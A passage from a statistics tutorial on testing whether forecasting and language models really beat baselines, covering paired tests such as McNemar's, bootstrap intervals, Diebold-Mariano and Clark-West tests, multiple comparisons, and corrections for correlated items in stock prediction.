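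The deflated Sharpe ratio does the same for trading rules. The Sharpe ratio is a rule's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The deflated version, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, compares the best rule's ratio with the maximum expected from equally many worthless rules. It also adjusts for the length of the record and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a trader tests 100 independent rules on five years of data and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If it were the only rule tested, the p-value would be about 0.0004. But the best of 100 worthless rules would average about 1.13 over five years, and the p-value against that figure is about 0.2. This is stricter than calculating how often the best of 100 worthless rules would reach 1.5, which is about 4% of the time. The deflated ratio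 tests whether the rule's true Sharpe ratio exceeds 1.13, so a rule can fail even if its true ratio is above zero.

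## Testing the model against a baseline on the same items

The binomial threshold treats the baseline's accuracy as a known number. In practice, the baseline's measured accuracy also varies by chance, and the baseline is usually tested on the same items as the model. Hard items lower both scores and easy items raise both, so subtracting one score from the other on each item removes much of the chance variation they share.

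If A and B are the two predictors' scores on an item, their average difference over n independent items has the variance

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n.

An unpaired test ignores the covariance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences for language models because even unrelated models tend to find the same questions hard. If the two scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

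When Murphy compared 12 versions of forecasting agents on 400 questions, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and differences between versions for only 2.7%. Comparing averages over different questions can therefore mislead. For example, Murphy's main agent scored 73.3 overall and Grok 4.20 scored 70.5, but Grok had forecast only the first of the two dates. On that date the agent scored 71.9, so half of its apparent lead came from questions Grok had not forecast.

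### McNemar's test

When every answer is either right or wrong, only the items on which the two predictors disagree can separate them. Let b be the number of items that only the model gets right and c the number that only the baseline gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

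For a reasonable number of disagreements, this follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and values above 3.84 have a p-value below 0.05. Suppose a model gets 620 of 1,000 items right and the baseline gets 600. The strength of the evidence depends on how often they disagree:

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 510 | 590 |
| Only the model right | 110 | 30 |
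| Only the baseline right | 90 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 290 | 370 |
| χ² | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| p-value | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 95% interval for the lead, in points | −0.8 to 4.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

Two hundred coin tosses often split as unevenly as 110 to 90, but forty rarely split as unevenly as 30 to 10. These p-values are two-sided, so they also count equally large leads for the baseline. Someone who decided in advance to test only whether the model is better can halve them.

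When there are two classes and the baseline always predicts the same one, the model and the baseline disagree only on the items where the model predicts the other class. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, so χ² = (72 − 28)² / 100 = 19.4, which favours the baseline with a p-value of about 0.00001. This p-value is too small because his items were not independent. In the thermal comfort study, the model that got 224 of one person's 231 answers right disagreed with "no change" only once, which is too few disagreements to show which predictor is better.

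The exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution instead of χ², and textbooks often recommend it for small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates the error rates of five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test averaged only 2% false positives, so it misses real differences too often. The plain χ² version's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never above 5.4%. The mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, never exceeded 5% and had almost as much power as the χ² version.

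The choice of test can matter near the significance threshold. In one example from Fagerland and colleagues, 161 cancer patients had a further course of treatment, after which 16 gained a complete response and 6 lost one. The p-value is 0.033 with χ², 0.035 with mid-p and 0.053 with the exact test. They advise against both the exact test and the "continuity correction", which subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts before squaring and has much the same fault.

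A small p-value applies only to the two trained predictors in the test. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, points out that McNemar's test doesn't measure how much the result would change with another training set or random start. To compare training methods when training takes little compute, Dietterich recommends five rounds of two-fold cross-validation, with a test designed for them. For methods that researchers can run only once, McNemar's was the only one of the study's five tests with an acceptable false positive rate.

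### Unpaired tests and overlapping intervals

The usual unpaired test for two proportions gives p = 0.36 for both columns of the table, because it uses only the totals of 620 and 600. It would miss the second lead, even though the paired evidence for that lead is strong. Turtel and colleagues used unpaired tests to compare their trained forecasters with the controls, although the forecasters and controls all forecast the same questions.

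An unpaired test can also be too lenient. Suppose a share price rises on 480 of 1,000 days, the baseline always predicts "up", and the model always predicts "down". One is right exactly when the other is wrong, so their scores have negative covariance. For the model's four-point lead, a one-sided unpaired test gives p = 0.04 and McNemar's test gives 0.10. In Dietterich's simulations, the unpaired test produced too many false positives in some settings and had too little power in others. Dietterich advises researchers never to use it for this purpose.

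Many readers compare two models informally by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. In the example with 1,000 items, the intervals run from 59% to 65% for the model and from 57% to 63% for the baseline, whichever column of the table is true. *Algorithm Comparison* (Raschka, 2018) likens this check to the unpaired test, but the overlap check is stricter. Even with independent test sets, two 95% intervals of equal width that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore usually good evidence of a difference, but overlap is inconclusive. For example, the overall intervals for Murphy's agent and its baseline overlap (71 to 76 and 68 to 72), yet the agent's paired lead of 3.4 points has a p-value below 0.01.

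### Sign flips and the paired bootstrap

McNemar's test doesn't work for Brier scores, partial credit or averages over several answers. The paired sign-flip test does:

1. Subtract the baseline's score from the model's on each item, with the sign arranged so that positive differences favour the model.
2. Average the differences.
3. Flip the sign of each difference with probability one half, and average again.
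4. Repeat step 3 many times, and calculate p = (b + 1) / (B + 1) as for the prediction shuffle, where b now counts the averages at least as high as the real one among B repetitions.

Flipping the sign of an item's score difference swaps the two predictors' scores on that item, which should not matter if the predictors are interchangeable. The sign flip tests whether one predictor outscores the other and, unlike the prediction shuffle, keeps every prediction with its own item.

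Suppose a model's Brier score is better than the baseline's by 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 on four questions and worse by 0.05 on a fifth, for a total lead of 0.45. There are 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these five differences, and three of them give a total of at least 0.45, so p = 3/32, or about 0.09. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, going through every pattern of signs gives the one-sided exact McNemar test, because the difference is zero on any question that both get right or both get wrong, and flipping the sign of zero changes nothing.

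Being interchangeable is a slightly stronger condition than being equal on average. A baseline might do a little better than the model on most items and much worse on a few, yet have the same average score. This hardly affects the test when there are many items, but it can when there are only a dozen.

Researchers can use the paired bootstrap to put an interval around the lead. They draw n items at random from the test set with replacement, keep both predictors' results for each item, and calculate the lead on the new set. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the leads forms the interval. This also works for scores that are not averages over items, such as F1 and AUROC, as long as each draw recalculates the whole score. Murphy's Brier Index is another such score, because it takes a square root after averaging. In each of 5,000 draws, Murphy recalculated the index for both forecasters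 before subtracting, whereas averaging the differences between single-item indices would have measured something else.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that takes a table of scores for each item and returns the lead, its interval and a paired permutation p-value. A useful check on any such set-up, from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), is to run the test on two samples of answers from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. All these procedures assume independent items, so related items have to be flipped or drawn together.

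### An interval for the skill score

A skill score divides by the baseline's error, which is estimated from a limited test set. People often calculate an interval for the model's score and convert its endpoints into skill scores, as if the baseline's score were exact. This ignores the random variation in the baseline's score and its correlation with the variation in the model's score.

The bootstrap solves this too, if each draw recalculates the model's and the baseline's scores and then the skill. The frequency that the baseline predicts stays fixed across draws if it comes from the training data, but has to be recalculated in each draw if it is the test set's own base rate.

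There is also a formula for large test sets. Let M and B be the average errors of the model and the baseline, so that skill is 1 − M/B, and let mᵢ and bᵢ be their errors on item i. The standard error of the skill is approximately

SD(mᵢ − (M/B) × bᵢ) / (B × √n).

In the example with 1,000 items, the model's error rate is 38% and the baseline's is 40%, so the skill is 0.05. Treating the baseline's score as exact gives a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.13 in both columns. Letting both scores vary gives −0.02 to 0.12 when the two predictors disagree on many items and 0.02 to 0.08 when they disagree on few. If their errors were unrelated, the correct interval would be −0.05 to 0.15, which is wider than the one that treats the baseline as exact.

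### Forecasts over time

Suppose a model and a baseline each forecast inflation three months ahead, every month. A surprise in March throws off both the January forecasts for April and the February forecasts for May. The differences in accuracy between the model and the baseline are then correlated from month to month, so the ordinary standard error of the average difference is usually too small.

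Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed a test that allows for this. It accepts almost any measure of error, including ones that punish forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. Let dₜ be the baseline's loss minus the model's at time t, d̄ its average over T forecasts, and h the number of periods ahead. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(ω² / T), with ω² = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁).

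Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart. Their sum, ω², is the long-run variance. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of good forecasts made h or more periods apart don't come from the same unexpected events. In large samples, DM follows a standard normal distribution if the two forecasters are equally accurate.

The test rejects too often in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out the standard correction, which dates from 1997. It multiplies DM by

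√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and compares the result with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

For example, 60 monthly forecasts made three months ahead might have an average lead of 0.12, a variance of 0.16, and covariances of 0.08 and 0.04. Ignoring the covariances gives a statistic of 2.32 and a p-value of about 0.02. Including them gives a long-run variance of 0.16 + 2 × (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.40, which lowers the statistic to 1.47. The correction lowers it further to 1.41, for a p-value of about 0.16.

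With few forecasts, the estimate of ω² can be negative, and then the statistic is undefined. In simulations of forecasts six periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with 8. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but this makes a two-sided test reject automatically. Harvey and colleagues got the best results from a 2016 test by Coroneo and Iacone, which uses a variance estimate that can't be negative.

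The test also assumes that the average lead is stable over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that if the average changes, the standard test becomes far too conservative and can lose power. A model that beats the baseline for two years and does worse than it for the next two may have the same average lead as one that never differs much from the baseline. Plotting the running total of dₜ will distinguish the two cases.

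### When the model contains the baseline

Suppose the baseline always forecasts the average, and the model is a regression that starts from the average and adds ten features. If the features are useless, their true weights are zero, but the regression has to estimate them from limited data and never gets exactly zero. These errors add noise to its forecasts that the baseline's don't have. With 200 training items, ten useless features raise the expected squared error by roughly 5%. Equal scores on the test set would therefore suggest that the features contain information.

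Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show how to correct for this. Let e₁ be the baseline's error, e₂ the model's error, and g the model's forecast minus the baseline's. Since e₂ = e₁ − g,

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁g − g².

If the extra features are useless, g is unrelated to the baseline's error and the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive, so the model is expected to lose by the average of g². Clark and West add that amount back and test whether the average of

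e₁² − (e₂² − g²)

is above zero. They divide it by its standard error, or by a long-run one for forecasts more than one period ahead, and reject above 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The true rate of false positives is then between about 1% and 5%. Without the adjustment, tests become so strict that they find almost nothing. At a nominal 10% level, the median rate of false positives over 48 sets of simulations was below 1% for the raw difference and about 8% for the adjusted one. The same problem arises with a "no change" baseline, which Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, treated first.

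One of their examples uses 80 quarterly forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2004. The baseline was a regression on the previous quarter's growth, and the model added an index of national economic activity. Both were re-estimated each quarter on the latest 67 quarters. The model's mean squared error was slightly higher than the baseline's, at 3.93 against 3.89. But subtracting the average of g², which was about 1, lowers the model's error to about 2.9, and the test statistic was 2.07. The index therefore contained information about growth. In a similar comparison for monthly share returns, the adjustment barely offset the larger model's higher error, and the statistic was 0.04.

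A significant result here means that the extra features contain information, which is enough for an economist who only wants to know whether the index is related to future growth. It doesn't mean that the model's forecasts are better to use. Their error was 3.93, slightly higher than the baseline's. Someone choosing between the forecasts should compare the unadjusted errors. In *Clark-McCracken test*, an answer on an online forum, Clark likewise recommends using the smaller model when it is the true one, because it should be more accurate in a finite sample.

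Moving the model's forecasts partway towards the baseline's can improve them, as it did for the forecasts that beat their own shuffle but lost to the base rate. In the growth example, moving them about halfway would have cut the error to roughly 3.65, lower than the error of either forecast alone, though that fraction was chosen with hindsight. The theory behind the adjustment covers least-squares regressions, so its thresholds may not hold for a neural network that takes the baseline's forecast as an input.

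### Beating every baseline, or at least one

Suppose a researcher tests a model against five baselines and wants to claim that it beats them all. If each test rejects at the 5% level, the researcher can make the whole claim at the 5% level, without using a stricter threshold for the individual tests.

To see why, suppose the claim is false, so at least one baseline is as good as the model. The researcher can make the false claim only if every test rejects, including the test against that baseline, which wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other tests to reject as well cannot raise that probability. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and it works however strongly the tests are correlated. Its p-value is the largest of the separate p-values, so p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 give an overall p-value of 0.04.

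Requiring the model to pass every test reduces statistical power. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, all five succeed only 33% of the time. The loss is usually smaller in practice, because the tests share the same model results and so tend to succeed or fail together. Choosing the strongest baseline on the validation set and testing only against that one avoids most of the loss.

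Murphy's agent scored higher than all three rival agents, but the data don't support a claim that it beats every one. Its paired leads over Cassi and Foresight-32B were significant, but its 1.4-point lead over Grok was not (p = 0.51).

A claim to beat at least one of several baselines needs the Bonferroni correction, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. With five baselines and a significance level of 0.05, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01. A researcher who reports each successful comparison separately also needs the correction.

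Rankings of language models contain many such claims. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions from a harder version of the test and concludes that claims about rank need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

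The intersection-union argument applies when one model is tested against several baselines. A researcher who tries twenty models and reports the one that beat every baseline still has to correct for the twenty tries.

### When the test finds no lead

A p-value above 0.05 may mean only that the test was too small to detect a difference. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) used McNemar's test to compare Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini on questions in German with incomplete background information. The p-value was 0.39, but the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extended about 25 points in each direction, so either model could have been far better than the other.

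Researchers should therefore report the interval and the smallest lead the test was likely to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, that lead is about 2.8 times the standard error of the paired difference. In the example with 1,000 items, it is 4.0 points with many disagreements and 1.8 points with few. By the same formula, detecting a two-point lead takes about 3,900 items if the predictors disagree on 20% of them, and about 780 if they disagree on 4%.

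The standard error for this calculation can come from validation data or an earlier study. Calculating power after the test from the observed lead adds no information, since the result depends only on the p-value.

Averaging several answers to each question can reveal smaller leads, as adding more questions does. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and averaging removes some of that noise. With 198 questions and typical amounts of variation, Miller's formula implies that using ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest detectable lead from about 13 points to about 7.

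Published intervals may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide, and the smallest detectable lead would grow by the same factor.

To conclude that a model has no useful lead, a researcher has to choose the smallest useful lead before the test and then check that the whole interval lies below it. With many disagreements, the interval in the example runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, which rules out a lead of five points but not one of three.

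## Shocks that hit many items at once

Suppose a model forecasts ten stocks on two days. Nine rise on the first day and one rises on the second. The model predicts "up" for all ten on the first day and "down" for all ten on the second, so it is right 18 times out of 20, or 90%.

Shuffling all 20 predictions together gives an expected accuracy of 50%, and only about one shuffle in 1,800 does as well as the model. Shuffling within each day leaves the accuracy at 90%, because all of a day's predictions are the same. The model therefore showed no skill at picking stocks. It called the direction of the market correctly on both days, but someone tossing one coin per day would do that a quarter of the time.

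Shared shocks, such as a market-wide fall, can make a model seem to know about individual stocks when it only knows about the market. They can also make a p-value far too small, because the test counts one lucky call many times. Some remedies fix only one of these problems.

### Effective sample size

Suppose the items come in groups of m, such as the stocks on one day, and c is the correlation between being right on one item and being right on another in the same group. The variance of the accuracy is then larger than it would be for independent items by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

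1 + (m − 1)c.

The effective sample size is the number of predictions divided by the design effect. With 100 stocks, 20 days and c = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so 2,000 predictions carry as much information as about 65 independent ones. The standard error of the accuracy rises from 1.1 to 6.2 percentage points, and the accuracy needed to beat a coin toss at the 0.05 level rises from about 52% to about 60%.

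Adding stocks barely increases the effective sample size. With 1,000 stocks per day, it is still only 66 or 67, because it can never exceed the number of days divided by c. Ten times as many days would raise it to about 650.

A quick way to spot the problem is to calculate the accuracy for each day separately. If the items were independent, daily accuracy with 100 stocks would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, but in this example it is about 28.

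The value of c depends on the model as well as the market, and it is highest for models that nearly always make the same prediction. Suppose the directions of any two stocks have a correlation of 0.3, rises and falls are equally common over time, and a model predicts "up" for a random share q of the stocks. Then c is (2q − 1)² × 0.3. For 100 stocks, the design effect is about 25 if the model predicts "up" for 95% of them, about 6 if it predicts "up" for 70%, and 1 if it predicts "up" for half.

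*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily "buy" and "sell" calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" more than 95% of the time. Claude's accuracy over the following 20 days was 48.1% in calm markets and 62.8% after the market had fallen. The share of all stocks that rose was 53.2% and 61.9% in the same conditions, so most of the change in Claude's accuracy came from the market.

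The design effect also applies when the three models vote. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three votes were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03 independent votes. The majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent voters with the same average accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

A group can also be one company observed over many periods. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, followed 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters, for a total of 89,931 observations. Because some financial measures change little from quarter to quarter, these were equivalent to between 3,645 and 58,452 independent observations, depending on the measure.

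### Labels relative to the market

The simplest remedy is to have the model predict whether a stock will beat the day's median return rather than whether it will rise. In the opening example, five of the ten stocks beat the median each day, so making the same prediction for all ten scores 50%.

Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, labelled each news article by whether the company's stock beat the market over three days. The market return is an average weighted towards large companies. If a few giant companies surge, most other stocks will fall short of that average on the same day, so one shock will affect many labels at once. Subtracting the day's median return instead of the market return avoids this.

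Subtracting the market return also leaves some of the market's movement in the labels. A stock's beta is the average percentage it moves when the market moves 1%. A stock with a beta of 1.5 tends to beat a rising market and lag a falling one, so a model could score well by predicting the market and identifying high-beta stocks. In Zhang's record, the betas of the three language models' calls ranged from 1.20 for DeepSeek to 1.61 for Claude. Subtracting beta times the market return corrects for this.

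Stocks also move together for reasons other than the market, such as company size or recent performance. In Zhang's record, a rule that combined the three models' calls gained 4.99% per 20 days after adjustment for the market (95% interval 0.92% to 6.13%). After adjustment for five standard factors and momentum, it gained 2.62% (−1.70% to 6.94%). The second calculation covers fewer dates, but it suggests that some of the apparent skill came from choosing types of stock that happened to do well.

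### Shuffles within dates, firms and industries

A restricted shuffle swaps predictions only between items in the same group. This keeps everything that the items in a group have in common, so a model has to distinguish between them to beat it. Different groups test for different knowledge:

| What the model can recognise | Shuffle everything | Shuffle within each date | Shuffle within each firm |
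|---|---|---|---|
| Days when most stocks rise | Beats it | Ties | Beats it |
| Firms that usually do well | Beats it | Beats it | Ties |
| Which firm will do well on which day | Beats it | Beats it | Beats it |

A model that can predict both which days and which firms have high returns would beat all three shuffles, even if its forecasts contained no information specific to a particular firm on a particular day. To rule this out, researchers have to subtract both the day's average and the firm's average from the forecasts and the returns.

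Kirtac describes both restricted shuffles. The firm shuffle reassigns the model's probabilities among firms on the same date, which should remove any information about individual firms. The date shuffle moves a firm's signals to other dates, which should remove any information about timing. But the paper reports no scores for either shuffle, so neither provides evidence about the model.

One of Zhang's results shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. A trading policy in the record sold a stock whenever DeepSeek's output was "sell", and the stock fell over the next 20 days in 58.5% of the policy's 53 sales. In similar market conditions, stocks fell about 43% of the time. That 15-point lead has a p-value of about 0.02 if the sales are treated as independent. But random stocks on the same dates fell 51.4% of the time, and Zhang's p-value against that baseline was 0.16. More than half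 of the lead therefore came from the dates of the sales, not the choice of stocks. The record contains only one major sell-off, which is too few to tell whether the choice of dates was skill or luck.

Guo and colleagues shuffled their stock forecasts within each horizon but not within each date, so a model could have beaten the shuffle by correctly predicting the overall market. Their 396 tasks, spread over about 14 months, are too few to shuffle within each date, but shuffling within each month would work.

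Shuffling within dates can still swap an oil company's signal with a software company's, even though news about oil moves all the oil stocks together. Bowles, Duch and Sorescu (2026), in *Talking to Digital Twins*, tested shuffling signals only within industries. They used a language model to imitate 81 people who post about investing on X. On 50 days between December 2025 and March 2026, they asked each "digital twin" whether to buy, hold or sell each of 429 large US stocks. Their main signal was the share of "buy" answers minus the share of "sell" answers.

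When this signal was ten percentage points higher, the stock's return relative to the S&P 500 was 19.0 basis points (0.19%) higher over the next five trading days and 44.4 higher over the next ten. The researchers then gave each stock's complete history of signals to another stock, repeated the analysis and did this 10,000 times for each type of placebo:

| | Five days | Ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Real signals | 19.0 | 44.4 |
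| Histories reassigned among all stocks, average | near 0 | near 0 |
| Histories reassigned within 12 industries, average | 11.4 | 25.3 |
| p-value against the industry placebo | 0.064 | 0.027 |

Almost 60% of the original effect remains in the industry placebo, where every stock has the signals of another company in its industry. This happens because both signals and returns are similar within an industry. If the twins favour chipmakers in a period when chipmakers do well, one chipmaker's signals will also fit another's returns. The remaining effect is evidence, at most, that the twins favoured the right industries.

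The remaining effect is weaker evidence of stock picking than the first placebo suggests. The researchers tested four versions of the signal at two horizons, and only four of the eight results were significant at the 10% level against the industry placebo. The twelve industries are also broad, so the rest of the effect could come from smaller groups of related companies. All the placebos use returns from the same three months, so they can show that the signals matched those returns unusually well, but not that the match would recur in another period.

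A stricter placebo doesn't always change the result. Roshka's *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026) forecast 93 quarterly series, including company investment and general economic indicators. Modelling the series partly in separate industry-based groups raised R² from 0.630 to 0.677. This gain was 7.8 standard deviations above the average for random groups of the same sizes. Random groups mix companies with economic indicators, which alone might make them do badly, so Roshka also kept the indicators separate and shuffled only the companies' industries. The gain was still 7.3 standard deviations above the average for these shuffles.

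Researchers should shuffle at the level at which the signal varies. *Trust and Lottery-Related Anomalies* (2026) uses a measure of trust that differs between ten US regions. One placebo test assigns companies to random regions, and the other swaps whole trust histories between regions. The second is safer because the study has only ten trust histories, however many companies it includes.

### Fixed effects, clustered errors and daily correlations

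A regression can make the same comparison as a shuffle within dates by including date fixed effects. These give each day its own intercept, which is equivalent to subtracting the day's average from both the forecasts and the returns. In the opening example, every forecast equals its day's average, so the subtraction makes every forecast zero, and the forecasts can't explain differences between stocks. Firm fixed effects similarly remove lasting differences between firms.

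Fixed effects don't make the items independent. After the market's movement has gone, oil companies still rise and fall together. Researchers therefore also cluster the standard errors, which lets errors in the same group have any correlation with one another. For the average accuracy, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall accuracy from each item's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong).
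2. Add up these differences within each day.
3. Square the daily totals, add them together, take the square root and divide by the number of items.

If a model does unusually well on some days and badly on others, the differences within a day add up instead of cancelling out, which increases the standard error.

Errors can also be correlated within a firm. A trading policy in Zhang's record made a profit of $4.99 million from 72 purchases, but two stocks, Micron and AMD, brought in $5.24 million and the others lost money overall. Treating the 72 purchases as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. To cluster by both date and firm, researchers add the variances from clustering by each, then subtract the variance with no clustering, which the sum counts twice.

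Kirtac combined these remedies in a test of next-day returns, with fixed effects for firms and dates and standard errors clustered by both. The coefficient on the sentiment score from LLaMA-3, a language model, was 0.312, which is 6.4 times its standard error. This is much better evidence that the score carries information about individual companies than a comparison with a global shuffle would be, but the test doesn't separate news about a company from news about its industry.

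In the same paper, Kirtac compared the models' accuracy with McNemar tests, which assume independent items. The test period had 190,236 articles, or about 455 per trading day. Even if c were just 0.01, the design effect would be about 5.5 and the effective sample size about 34,000. LLaMA-3's lead of 2.4 points over the next-best model would still be clear at that size, but a lead of a few tenths of a point might not be.

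Clustered standard errors work poorly with few groups. In the opening example, accuracy is 90% on both days, so both daily totals are zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. A few dozen groups is a common minimum, and even that may not be enough if the event under study occurs in only a few of them. Jonnalagedda and colleagues marked 87 of their results as unreliable for that reason.

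Reducing each day to a single number is often simpler. The researcher ranks the stocks by forecast and by return, calculates the correlation between the two rankings, and repeats this for every day. The test is then whether the average daily correlation is above zero:

t = average / (standard deviation / √number of days).

Suppose the average correlation is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.12. Then t is 1.1 with 20 days, which is weak evidence, and 4.0 with 250 days, which is strong evidence. The number of stocks doesn't appear in the formula, although more stocks make each day's correlation less noisy.

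If the returns cover several days, neighbouring correlations share some returns, so they are not independent. The long-run variance from the Diebold–Mariano test corrects for this. Bowles and colleagues used a similar method, with a regression slope for each day instead of a rank correlation, and estimated effects of 17.5 basis points over five days and 38.5 over ten.

They also tested whether the twins could predict the market as a whole, which shows how little information a short period contains about shared shocks. They found no reliable relationship in regressions between optimism and later returns, even though the S&P 500 returned 2.97 percentage points more in the ten days after the most optimistic fifth of days than after the least optimistic fifth. Their 53 days contain only about five ten-day periods that don't overlap, and asking about more stocks would not increase that number.

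### Shifting a series in time

Shuffling dates creates a different problem, because it destroys the correlation between neighbouring days. Two unrelated series that both change slowly can appear to move together for months. If each has a correlation of 0.9 between one day and the next, 250 days carry about as much information about their relationship as 26 independent days. A shuffled series can't produce such long coincidences, so the real forecasts may beat it by luck.

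A circular time shift moves a series of forecasts along in time but keeps their order. With a shift of 40 days, the forecast for day 1 moves to day 41, and the last 40 forecasts wrap around to the beginning. The forecasts remain as smooth as before but no longer line up with their own outcomes. Shifting every stock's forecasts by the same number of days also preserves the links between stocks.

The shift has to be longer than the period the test examines. Jonnalagedda and colleagues compared eight nulls in a study of how company decisions, such as taking on debt, affect financial measures, such as revenue. For 651 pairs of a decision and a measure, accounting experts labelled whether the decision directly affects the measure. A simple statistical test then scored each pair by comparing companies that made the decision with companies that didn't. The test ranked direct pairs above the others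 with an AUROC of 0.658. This result measures agreement between the data and the experts rather than forecasting skill, but the nulls work in the same way.

The test looked for effects over four quarters. Shifting every decision by one quarter gave an AUROC of 0.627 in one direction and 0.675 in the other, because much of the real effect was still inside the four-quarter window. Shifts of five to eight quarters gave AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.507, so the main null used only shifts of at least five quarters.

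| Comparison | AUROC | Lead of the real result (0.658) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the experts' labels for each decision | 0.501 | 0.157 |
| Shift each company's decisions by at least five quarters | 0.538 | 0.120 |
| Highest of the shift nulls | 0.556 | 0.102 |
| Use only the labels of other decisions, with no company data | 0.860 | −0.202 |

The shift nulls exceed 0.5 because they change the dates of decisions but not which companies made them. Companies that take on debt may differ from others in every quarter, and these differences are larger for some financial measures than for others. The experts' direct labels also cluster on certain measures. Decisions with the wrong dates can therefore still rank the pairs better than chance.

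The real result beat all 400 repetitions of every null, so the data contain some information about the experts' labels. Its lead over the most lenient null is 1.5 times its lead over the strictest. The last row shows that knowing which financial measures usually have direct labels is enough for an AUROC of 0.860. When the researchers removed this advantage by comparing pairs only within the same measure, the test's AUROC was 0.564.

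Subtracting each method's null from its score can also reverse a ranking. Longitudinal LiNGAM, a more complex method for finding causes, had an AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.658 for the simple test. But its shift null was 0.643, so it beat its null by only 0.057, less than half the simple test's margin of 0.120.

One practical drawback of shifts is that there may be few of them. With 31 quarters and a minimum distance of five, only 22 shifts are possible if every company moves together, so the p-value can't fall below 1/23, or about 0.04. Jonnalagedda and colleagues shifted each company separately in their main null, which allows far more arrangements but breaks any links between companies that acted in the same quarter. Their result doesn't depend on this choice, since shifting all the companies together by five quarters or more gave an AUROC no higher than about 0.55.

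### Tests of direction

Economists have two standard tests of whether someone can predict the direction of a market. Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton published theirs in 1981. It uses two probabilities:

- p₁, the probability of forecasting a fall when the market falls
- p₂, the probability of forecasting a rise when the market rises

A forecaster with no ability has p₁ + p₂ = 1. For example, someone who says "up" 70% of the time at random catches 70% of the rises and 30% of the falls. A sum above 1 indicates some ability, however often the forecaster says "up". For Finley's tornado forecasts, the corresponding sum is 28/51 + 2,680/2,752 = 1.523. Subtracting 1 gives Peirce's measure of 0.523.

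The test is the prediction shuffle for yes-or-no forecasts, with an exact p-value from the hypergeometric distribution.

The Pesaran–Timmermann test, from 1992, is an approximation for large samples. It compares the accuracy with the expected accuracy of the shuffled forecasts. If a share q of the forecasts and a share r of the outcomes are "up", the statistic is, apart from a small correction,

S = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / (2 × √(q(1 − q) × r(1 − r) / n)).

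The earlier model had q = 0.7, r = 0.6 and a three-percentage-point lead over its shuffle. With 1,000 shares, S = 0.03 / 0.0142 = 2.1, which gives about the same p-value as the shuffle did (0.02).

Both tests assume that each forecast is a separate trial. This is reasonable for monthly forecasts of the market if the forecast periods don't overlap, but not for forecasts of many stocks on the same day. In the opening example, the Henriksson–Merton p-value is 0.0005 and the Pesaran–Timmermann p-value is 0.0002, even though the model made only two independent calls.

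Persistence over time can also cause false positives, for instance when a forecaster says "up" for months during a long rise. In 2009, Pesaran and Timmermann published a version of their test that allows for this. Another solution is to regress the outcome on the forecast, both coded 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", with clustered standard errors. The slope is the share of stocks that rise after an "up" forecast minus the share that rise after a "down" forecast. It is zero under the same null hypothesis, but its standard error allows for the links between items.

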